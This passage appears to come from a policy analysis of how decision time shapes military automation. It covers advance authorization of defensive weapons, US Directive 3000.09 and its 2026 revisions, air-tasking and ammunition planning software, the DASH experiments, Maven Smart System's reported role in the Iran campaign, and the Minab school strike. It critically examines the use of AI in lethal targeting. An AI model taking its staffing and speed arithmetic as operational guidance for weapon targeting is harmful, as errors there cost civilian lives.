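When q is close to zero, the formula always favours removing the reviewer, but the staff still have to decide whether the machine should act at all. With the first set of figures, an unreviewed machine's errors cause a loss of 10 per action, so the staff should leave it switched off unless the action is worth more than 10. Real losses are also harder to compare than these figures, because they include lives. Walsh and colleagues point out that law, custom or ethics may rule out some choices.

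The harm an error does depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the action. A supply convoy on the wrong road can turn round, wasting some fuel and delivering late.

The staff must also be able to specify the right response beforehand. Software can apply a rule such as "Intercept any ballistic missile that will land inside the base", but "Strike if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive" depends on facts that nobody can list in advance, such as who has just walked into the building.

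Finally, supervision works only if the supervisor can see errors in time to correct them. If a convoy takes a wrong turn, the supervisor can see it on the map with hours left to correct it. But if software misidentifies a ship, the display doesn't show that anything is wrong. Supervised automation then gives no more protection than full automation, however much time there is.

The table combines these considerations.

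| Is there time for a useful check? | What would an error do? | Can the staff specify the right response beforehand? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any harm | No | Decision support |
| Yes | Harm that is serious, permanent or hard to notice | Yes | Approval before action |
| Yes | Harm that is small, reversible and quickly visible | Yes | Supervised automation |
| Only enough to stop an obvious mistake | Any harm | Yes | Supervised automation under advance authorization |
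| No | Small or reversible harm | Yes | Full automation under advance authorization |
| No | Serious or permanent harm | Yes | The same, but only if failing to act would be worse |
| Too little | Any harm | No | No automatic action: find more time or another defence |

A single level of automation rarely suits every part of a large task, so the staff should choose a level for each step. The same air plan might use full automation to convert file formats, supervised automation to update fuel figures, and decision support to choose targets.

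### Deciding in advance

Advance authorization lets people make the decision before an attack, when they have time to think. Suppose a ship's captain authorizes the defensive system to engage any object that approaches from the north between 18:00 and 20:00, below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s. The captain can spend an afternoon setting these criteria with a lawyer, an intelligence officer and a map of the civilian air routes. When a missile that meets them appears, the system fires without further approval. The captain has decided which kinds of object the system may engage, and the system determines whether a particular object qualifies.

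The captain gives up the use of anything learned after giving the authorization. If a damaged friendly jet with a dead radio comes in low and fast from the north at 19:00, it meets every condition. Even if someone on the bridge has just heard that a jet is in trouble, that information can't affect the outcome unless the authorization includes a condition for it or somebody cancels the authorization in time.

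The risk grows with the length of the authorization and with the rate at which the environment changes. If events that would make an authorization wrong arrive at random, on average once every T hours, the chance that it is still right after t hours is

e^(−t/T)

If the information behind an authorization changes at random, once a day on average, the chance that it has not changed is 92% after two hours, 61% after 12 and 37% after 24. If it changes every six hours on average, the chance after two hours is 72%. In sensor management aboard a radar aircraft, Walsh and colleagues found that the enemy's forces, the rules for identifying aircraft and the special instructions could all change daily, so an authorization based on that information should not last a week.

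A short expiry time on the authorization is the simplest protection, because it works even if communications fail. Cancelling an authorization requires a working link to the weapon, which an enemy may be jamming. The captain should also name an officer whose job is to watch for changes and cancel the authorization, since everyone else will be busy.

### The American rules

US forces cannot freely choose a row from the table. Their main rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides.

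The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require an operator to approve every shot, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets on their own. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless said that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must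 end the engagement or request more input from the operator. This resembles an advance authorization that expires, though a weapon with one second left can only end the engagement because the operator has no time to respond.

Speed matters explicitly in one exemption from the senior review, which covers weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". (Saturation means more threats at once than the people or the system can handle.) To qualify, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

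- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages materiel targets, meaning objects and not people.
- It provides local defence for an installation with personnel or for a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. Exempt weapons still need testing and appropriate human judgement. A short time budget alone does not exempt a weapon, so an autonomous weapon that hunts vehicles behind enemy lines needs the full review however briefly its targets appear. Supervision also gives operators little control when each interception allows only a second, because they can only switch the system off before later shots.

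The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, which involve some of the shortest decision times, or to systems that are not weapons. The second exclusion appears to leave out software that proposes targets for people to approve, even if they have only seconds for each. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result) as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring such software under the directive, but frequent updates could then mean frequent reviews, because a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms already requires a new review.

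### What changed in 2026

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. When the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. The memorandum removes the limits set by suppliers' contracts and leaves those set by law and the department's own policies. The department can rewrite its policies, so "lawful" is a looser standard than the 2023 directive. The memorandum does not affect how long an operator needs to make a decision.

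In April the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on choosing targets. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The chapter contrasts these with current systems, in which a person initiates the action. In the terms used here, that is a move from approval before action to supervised automation. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems, though whether they do depends on how both sides behave. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

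On 5 June the president ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Anyone applying the 2023 provisions should check that they are still in force.

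A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if a rapid update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His concern about testing fits the RAND panel's reasoning, since checks before fielding matter more when operators have less time to check a system in use. An article in Just Security recommends narrower changes, mainly to the definitions, because officials and critics use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, even though the directive's exemptions depend on those terms.

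### The UN talks

International rules have added little so far. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The group's latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

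The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, while some groups are calling for regulation or a ban. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons or sets a minimum time for human review. The general law of war still applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. A commander who authorizes a machine in advance must be able to meet those duties for every engagement the authorization allows.

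## Weeks to hours: supply, staff planning and the daily air plan

Officers with hours or days to decide can review a computer's proposal. The difficulty is getting correct information into the computer and finding enough people to check its output. Ammunition supply illustrates the first problem, and is one of two case studies in which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked out, step by step, what AI decision support could do for a headquarters.

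### Ammunition resupply

An Army artillery unit gets its ammunition in four steps.

1. Planners forecast how much the guns will need, based on the planned targets, the enemy's situation and the pace of operations.
2. Each firing unit reports what it has, what it has used, and what it expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours.
3. Staff officers check the reports, find out what the depots hold and write the order.
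4. Logistics planners choose trucks and routes. They coordinate with the supply points, the receiving units and the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

Staffs do most of this by voice, email, chat and spreadsheet, and the unit reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

The time available to decide on resupply depends on how fast the guns fire. Suppose a battery has 400 rounds and fires 100 a day, and a delivery takes two days to load and arrive. The stock lasts four days, so the staff has two days to decide. At 200 rounds a day, the stock lasts only two days and the staff has no time to decide. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose this case because the Maven Smart System, the software US forces use to speed up targeting, lets artillery fire sooner and so run out sooner.

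A wrong report can lose a unit more time than slow planning. If the battery firing 100 rounds a day is reported to have 400 rounds but has only 320, it will run out 19 hours earlier than expected, however quickly the staff writes the order.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven, which already holds the planned targets. An Army project is developing digital stock reports to replace the current, unreliable ones. With those reports and the depots' records, the extended software could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send, and could produce a delivery plan in minutes. Parcel companies solve similar scheduling problems every day, though military deliveries may also have to travel off-road or under fire. These capabilities are still projected, because nobody has yet built or timed the complete system.

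Building the software is easier than getting the information, which sits in transport companies, depots and firing units that often treat it as local paperwork. Over the past 20 years US forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units in near real time, but they have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers. The people who hold this data worry that others will misread it or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think these worries are reasonable, and want the people who hold the data to help design the system instead of withholding it.

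Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum orders the services to catalogue their data and open access to it. That may help, but a Pentagon review called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and a deputy secretary issued another instruction in 2021.

### Army staff planning

Army units with a command staff use a seven-step planning routine called the military decision-making process. The staff receives the mission, analyses it and develops several courses of action. It then war-games each one against the enemy's likely responses and compares the results. The commander picks one, and the staff writes and issues the order. Operations, intelligence and logistics officers take part, and the work usually lasts days, or hours when time is short.

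Each headquarters also uses up time that the units below it need. Army doctrine's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should take no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. The table applies the rule to a mission that starts in 48 hours. The last column shows the case where software lets the division finish in half the time.

| Who is planning | Hours if the division takes 16 | Hours if the division takes 8 |
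|---|---|---|
| Division | 16 | 8 |
| Brigade | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Battalion | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Company | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Left for platoons | 9.5 | 11.9 |

Every unit below the division gains a quarter more time, even if it has no AI of its own. The gain disappears if the division keeps its 16 hours and uses them to improve the plan. That might still be better when the plan is doubtful, because four levels of command will build on any mistake in it.

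### The 72-hour air plan

The air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into one day of flights, is more rigid. Its nominal 72-hour timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and the Air Force's 2024 manual keeps it. A cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. The table lists the planning stages and what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to contribute.

| Stage | Hours before flying begins | What people do | What software might do |
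|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Strategy staff turn the commander's aims into a directive | Outside the case study |
| Targets | 60–36 | Targeting staff propose, check and rank targets | Keep one current record in place of spreadsheets and slides |
| Weapons and allocation | 48–18 | Planners choose weapons for each target, then assign aircraft, crews and tankers in the master air attack plan (MAAP) | Gather the facts for choosing weapons, and draft the allocation in minutes |
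| Orders | 18–12 | A production team sets call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and airspace rules | Write nearly all of it for people to review |

In the last 12 hours the squadrons plan their own missions in detail from the finished order.

While crews fly one day's plan, the staff of an air operations centre prepares the next two, so a new plan comes out every 24 hours even though each takes 72 hours to make. Making each plan in less time would therefore let a commander react sooner, but it would not by itself put more aircraft in the air.

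One benefit of a single current record is safety. Classification rules and poor communications often force staffs to edit separate copies of the target list. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another is still working from yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb the building.

A single record is useful only if it is complete, and air planners have the same trouble with data as the Army's logisticians. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target needs four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two suitable aircraft that can carry two missiles each. Without the pilots' training records, the software can't tell whether they are qualified to fire that missile, so someone has to ask the squadron.

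### Why a late target upsets the plan

The target list locks 36 hours before flying begins. A target added just before the lock waits 36 to 60 hours to be struck, depending on when in the day the mission flies. A target that just misses the lock goes on the next day's list and waits 60 to 84 hours. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom witnessed it, this wait repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

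Adding a target late disrupts unrelated missions. Suppose that 30 hours before flying begins, a commander adds a bridge in the south that needs four strike aircraft. The planners take four from a raid in the north. That raid's escorts and jamming aircraft now have nobody to protect, and the tanker for the whole group is in the wrong place. If the planners move the tanker south, a second northern raid that was going to share it can't reach its target. The four aircraft may need different bombs, and every change needs new times, frequencies and air corridors. Planners can work through these changes by hand in simple cases, but not for dozens of targets at a day's notice. Software could trace the consequences quickly and show the planners several ways to fit the target in.

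Commanders can also strike an urgent target outside the cycle, using aircraft already on alert or in the air. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that only a limited number of targets can be struck this way. Yet Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) report in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, a RAND study for the Air Force, that 79% of the aim points in the 2003 Iraq campaign were for targets planned outside the cycle. They add that such missions are less efficient and riskier, partly because aircraft may have to circle for a long time, relying on tankers for fuel, until someone finds a target.

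### How much shorter the cycle could be

The three stages that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to speed up total 60 hours, but two of them overlap, so they occupy only 48 hours of the 72-hour cycle. If software did all that work instantly, guidance and the squadrons' preparation would still take 24 hours, so the cycle could become at most three times as fast.

The most specific projection is that allocation might take a few hours with software, including review. It now takes 12 to 18 hours, judging by a 2005 Air Force thesis. If it took three hours instead of 15 and everything else stayed the same, the cycle would fall from 72 hours to 60. Lingel and colleagues warn that a 72-hour cycle works badly against an enemy who can achieve his objectives in 60 hours, and the projected saving would not solve that problem.

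The two studies also differ on what takes up the time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco blame the complexity of the planning and the limits of the tools. Lingel and colleagues say that coordination meetings take up much of the cycle, and also cite reviews by commanders and lawyers and the need to bring in coalition partners. A program that allocates aircraft in minutes would not shorten a legal review. It might make some meetings unnecessary, if people hold them mainly to find out which version of a spreadsheet is right. An air operations centre should time its own meetings before it counts on such a program to save time.

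### A timed test on a small air plan

Walsh and colleagues measured how long a computer takes to do the allocation itself. They ran the quick rule and the exact solver, the two programs they had scored for the MAAP, on a test problem with 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft of five types, four tankers and eight bases. Each mission needed one to seven aircraft and had a value. The missions fell into three tiers of importance, and a top-tier mission was worth many times as much as a bottom-tier one.

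| Result | Quick rule | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 2 seconds | 10 hours |
| Shortfall from the best possible total value | 17% | 2% |
| Missions scheduled | 31 | 32 |
| Top, middle and bottom tier | 19, 6, 6 | 21, 7, 3 |
| Missions refuelled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |

(The solver's three tiers add up to 31, one fewer than its stated total.)

The quick rule again did not account for how many aircraft each mission used, while the solver left out some missions that needed many aircraft and fitted in more top-tier missions. The solver also timed missions in the same area so that they could share a tanker.

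On 100 smaller problems, each with ten missions drawn at random from the 50, the solver always found the best plan and the quick rule found it 46% of the time.

The solver overtook the quick rule after ten minutes and spent the rest of its ten hours closing the last 15 percentage points or so. MAAP planners have 24 hours, so they can easily wait ten minutes. The quick rule is better only when something changes and a new plan is due almost at once. Even then, the staff can give the quick plan to the solver as a starting point and let it improve the plan until time runs out. Walsh and colleagues recommend this combination. It scored 200 on their suitability scale, only one point more than the quick rule alone, which suggests that the scale is poor at detecting an obvious practical advantage.

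The test was much easier than a real air plan. Every aircraft was available all day, any tanker could refuel any aircraft, refuelling took no time, and the missions were already partly planned. The solver would take far longer with hundreds of targets, although computers and solvers have improved since 2020. The values were also invented, so the 17% shortfall in value does not measure the loss of military effect.

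An efficient plan may also be more fragile. If one tanker flight serves seven or eight missions instead of two or three, a breakdown disrupts more missions. Planners can allow for such risks if they think of them beforehand. When Walsh and colleagues set the solver to prefer aircraft from the same base, which helps when communications are poor, the average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4 and the plan lost no value.

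### The DASH experiments

Walsh and colleagues did not ask human planners to solve the same problem. The US Air Force has compared people with software on the same problems in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams, most of them from companies, get about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, and military crews then work through invented problems. The crews have minutes instead of days, but they do some of the work that air planners do, such as choosing weapons and arranging supporting aircraft.

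In the first experiment, in spring 2025, crews made decisions seven times as fast with AI as without it and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The software made errors about as often as people did. The crews worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

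In DASH-2, held in July 2025, staff officers and software each matched weapons to targets. The officers produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) calls this 400 times faster, which is correct for the time per option. The software finished its whole set 120 times faster than the officers finished theirs. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes a much lower figure of 16 times from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. These figures can't all measure the same thing, so anyone quoting one should say what it measures.

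Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's options were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

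Both accounts can be true, since people also propose plans that would not work. The result also suggests that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco may be too cautious about using AI to choose weapons. They expect AI to be unreliable at this and leave the choice to experienced planners, but tools developed in two weeks matched people on a simple version of the task.

The task in DASH-3, in September 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting forces. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best system took less than a minute, and 97% of its options were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable.

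The Air Force itself judged whether the options were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* names the judges or gives their criteria, so "viable" could mean anything from having enough fuel to being what an experienced commander would choose. Judges who knew which options came from a computer might also have marked them differently. A better test would have outside experts score the options against published criteria without knowing who or what produced them.

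The comparison is also between the best of several systems and people in general. Picking the top scorer after the test overstates how good it is, because its high score is partly luck. Suppose seven systems each produce viable options 80% of the time, and the judges mark 30 options from each. The top score will be about 90% on average. Luck of this kind is too small to explain a gap between 48% and 97%, but it is a reason to expect the winning system to score below 97% next time. Results for all the systems, and for the best human crew, would make the comparison fairer.

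The conditions probably mattered more. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The company behind the best system had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, and the one-minute figure excludes that work. The organisers also added weather by hand, because the simulation could not include it fully. A real air staff working on familiar problems would presumably do much better than 48%.

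Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97% of the time, with nobody catching errors in between, only 67% of plans would be free of mistakes. In January 2026 Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of the steps in a larger experiment called MASH, which connected tools from different companies. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This is one person's account, and the team had also gained a week's practice. The operators doubled as evaluators, while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments.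 This arrangement is useful for improving a tool but doesn't measure its performance well. The data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported on the experiment.

In a later DASH experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the experiment's findings on workload and on buying software, but gives no new figures for speed or viability.

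### The cost of checking

None of these speeds includes the time that an officer needs to decide whether an option would work. If checking takes three minutes per option, the ten options from DASH-2 take 30 minutes. The staff made three of their own in 16. For the software to be ready first, the officer would have to check each option in 95 seconds or less. (If a second officer also spent three minutes on each of the staff's options, the staff would need 25 minutes, so the two methods would be fairly close.)

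Checking takes much less time if the officer needs only one workable option rather than the best of ten, because the officer can stop at the first one that passes.

| Share of options that are viable | Average time to find a viable one | Chance that all ten are viable |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 6.3 minutes | Less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 4.3 minutes | 3% |
| 97% | 3.1 minutes | 74% |

Even at 97%, about one set of ten in four contains an option that would fail, so the officer can't safely pick one unread.

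The table assumes that errors are independent, but errors from a single program often aren't. If the software ignores cloud, all ten options may rely on infrared weapons, and the officer will reject them all. Ten options from one program can therefore be less useful than three from officers who think differently from one another.

Checkers also miss things. Suppose 70 of 100 options are viable, and the officer approves all of those and catches 24 of the 30 bad ones. The other six bad options get through, making up about 8% of those approved. Subtle errors of the kind Claude described are the most likely to get through, and officers may check less carefully once they trust the software.

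Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At three minutes each, checking one company's solutions would take more than 300 hours. The software therefore has to rank the solutions and discard most of them, so part of the decision happens before any officer sees a plan.

A second program can do some of the checking by applying rules to data, for example to test whether an infrared weapon suits the weather or an aircraft has enough fuel. If the software rejects the options that fail, the officer can use the three minutes to judge whether the plan serves the commander's purpose and what it would do to people near the target. However, the rules will cover only the problems that someone has anticipated.

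### Speed or review

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that a staff could use the hours saved by planning software either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. If faster allocation saved 12 hours in the air tasking cycle, the staff could keep the target list open until 24 hours before flying instead of 36, or still lock it at 36 hours and spend the 12 hours examining the plan.

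A later lock can improve the decision as well as speed it up, because the information is newer. If the intelligence about a target changes at random, once every 72 hours on average, the chance that it is unchanged is 61% after 36 hours and 72% after 24. That is a good reason to lock later when the target is a vehicle park that empties and fills. An underground bunker will stay in the same place, so the staff would do better to spend the time checking what is inside and who lives nearby.

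Review also takes people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to reduce staff numbers and free those who remain for oversight, but a commander who sends officers elsewhere loses them as reviewers. Suppose ten officers spend three hours reviewing 300 targets. Each target gets six minutes of one officer's time, or three minutes if the commander keeps only five officers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time hard judgements need once the software makes the rest of the work look easy. A commander who wants the review should set its hours and staff before deciding how much to cut. Otherwise the saved time will probably be used to act faster, since the waiting is what frustrated Franks in 2003.

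## Minutes: finding, approving and striking targets

A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel at noon is not in the day's air plan and may be gone by 12:30. Someone has to find it, identify it, get permission to attack it and direct a weapon at it while it is still there. In US doctrine, the steps of this kill chain are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table splits them further because the middle steps involve most of the judgement.

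| Step | What software can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scanning video and images | Waiting for a drone or satellite to pass over |
| Identify | Comparing the object with other intelligence | Taking a second look, especially at decoys and camouflage |
| Locate | Calculating coordinates | Keeping a sensor on something that moves |
| Check civilian risk and law | Searching no-strike lists, estimating the blast | Watching who comes and goes, weighing harm against gain |
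| Choose a weapon | Ranking aircraft and munitions | Confirming that the crew can do it |
| Approve | Assembling the file and sending it to the right person | The commander's judgement |
| Strike | Sending the order | The weapon's journey |
| Assess | Comparing images from before and after | Waiting for the smoke to clear |

Software helps most with searching, looking things up and passing messages. It helps much less when people have to wait for something to happen. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether families sleep in a building has to wait for somebody to watch it at night.

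The time a weapon takes to reach its target can matter more than any of the staff work. If a launcher will stay in place for 20 minutes and the nearest armed aircraft is 150 km away, flying there at 900 km/h takes ten minutes and leaves ten for everything else. An aircraft already circling 30 km away needs only two minutes, which leaves 18. This is one advantage of bombing from directly overhead, which US commanders were turning to by the fourth day of the Iran campaign.

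Faster searching also creates work for the analysts who check the results. Suppose a program scans images of 10,000 ordinary trucks and 20 launchers. It spots 90% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. It marks 118 vehicles, only 18 of them launchers, and an analyst who spends a minute on each needs nearly two hours. If commanders want the launchers struck sooner than that, they need more analysts, a more accurate program, or a willingness to accept that some of the trucks will not get a proper check.

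### What Maven Smart System does

The main US software for this work is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to analyse drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map that shows satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents together. In 2024, Central Command (Centcom), the US headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding it from 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a box, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley,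 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

In the terms used here, Maven is decision support with approval before action. The software still influences the choice of target and weapon because it determines which boxes appear and which weapons are listed first.

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the 2026 campaign. The drop in bad weather is the more useful finding, because a person checking the image also sees least in those conditions.

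### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It goes back to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reported that the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

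That wording compares a cell with what may be a cell plus everyone who supported it. If the 2003 cell itself had 50 people, comparing the cells alone would show a drop from 50 to 20, a much smaller reduction in staff. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco left out this distinction, writing that 20 people had done work that required 2,000. The 20 had support too. At least 21 companies helped to develop the software, and some of the people Probasco interviewed put the number of companies as high as 70.

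The tasks don't match well either. The corps fired at practice targets in exercises, with no enemy trying to deceive it and no civilians living nearby. The 2003 cell served an air campaign, while the corps was mainly speeding up artillery, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call air tasking significantly more complex than the Army's targeting cycle. Probasco does not say which measure the corps matched. It could be the number of targets, the time per target or the share of correct decisions, and a cell could handle many targets quickly while getting many decisions wrong.

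A large reduction in labour is still plausible, because without Maven the Army's fire coordinators had no easy access to satellite images and did much of the process by hand. But this comparison cannot establish that Maven allows a hundredth as many people to do the same work equally well.

The claim also affects how much review a commander can expect. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, and the best support comes from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven. Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts would have 33 times as long to think about each target. With a hundredth as many analysts, each target would get only a third of the original time, and if the number of targets also rose tenfold, a thirtieth. Cukor was speaking loosely and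 the 100-to-1 ratio is doubtful, so the exact fractions are unreliable. As with the air plan, the saved time improves review only if commanders let analysts keep some of it.

The Army's leaders hope to go further, with firing units making 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these decisions and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That is plenty of time to dismiss an obvious lorry but very little to work out who is inside a house.

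### The first days of Operation Epic Fury

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this is ten times the rate possible before Maven, but does not name an earlier campaign for comparison. iHLS's *AI in the War Room* reports second-hand a higher rate of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. That figure covers the joint campaign with Israel, so two militaries with separate staffs shared the work. If the figure is accurate, there was a strike about every 48 seconds, and ten reviewers working in parallel would have had about eight minutes for each.

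Much of the planning, as already noted, came long before the first strike, so such intervals do not show how long people had to decide. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says officers added hundreds of possible targets in the weeks before the attack. If they added 500 over three weeks, the staff had to check about 24 a day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a further human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Ten reviewers working all 48 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Critics often treat the intervals as the decision time. An essay in War on the Rocks, for example, says that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds per targeting decision.

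The formula fits mobile launchers better, because nobody can approve a launcher's position a week ahead. The Pentagon has not published how many first-day targets were mobile launchers, how many reviewers it had or how long they took, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual review time.

Commanders have been more forthcoming about the benefits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Cooper did not say which processes, but Stanley was more specific. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven combined information on enemy positions, picked the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans of attack with routes and munitions. These are the searching, matching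 and drafting steps in the table above. Neither man said that AI had shortened the legal review or the commander's decision.

Accounts of what language models did are harder to reconcile. Maven ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulating battles. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly. In that account, Claude was an add-on that helped link Maven's other parts and made them easier to use, and much of the system is older than any language model. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarized documents.

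These descriptions may overlap. A model that summarizes 40 reports on a compound is helping to identify a target, even if an officer makes the recommendation, and it can do harm by leaving out the one report that mentions children. There is no public record of what Centcom's staff asked the model or how they used its answers, so the claim that Claude chose targets in Iran and the claim that it had no influence on the choice both go beyond the evidence.

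### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Early reports put the dead at 165 or 175. By 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

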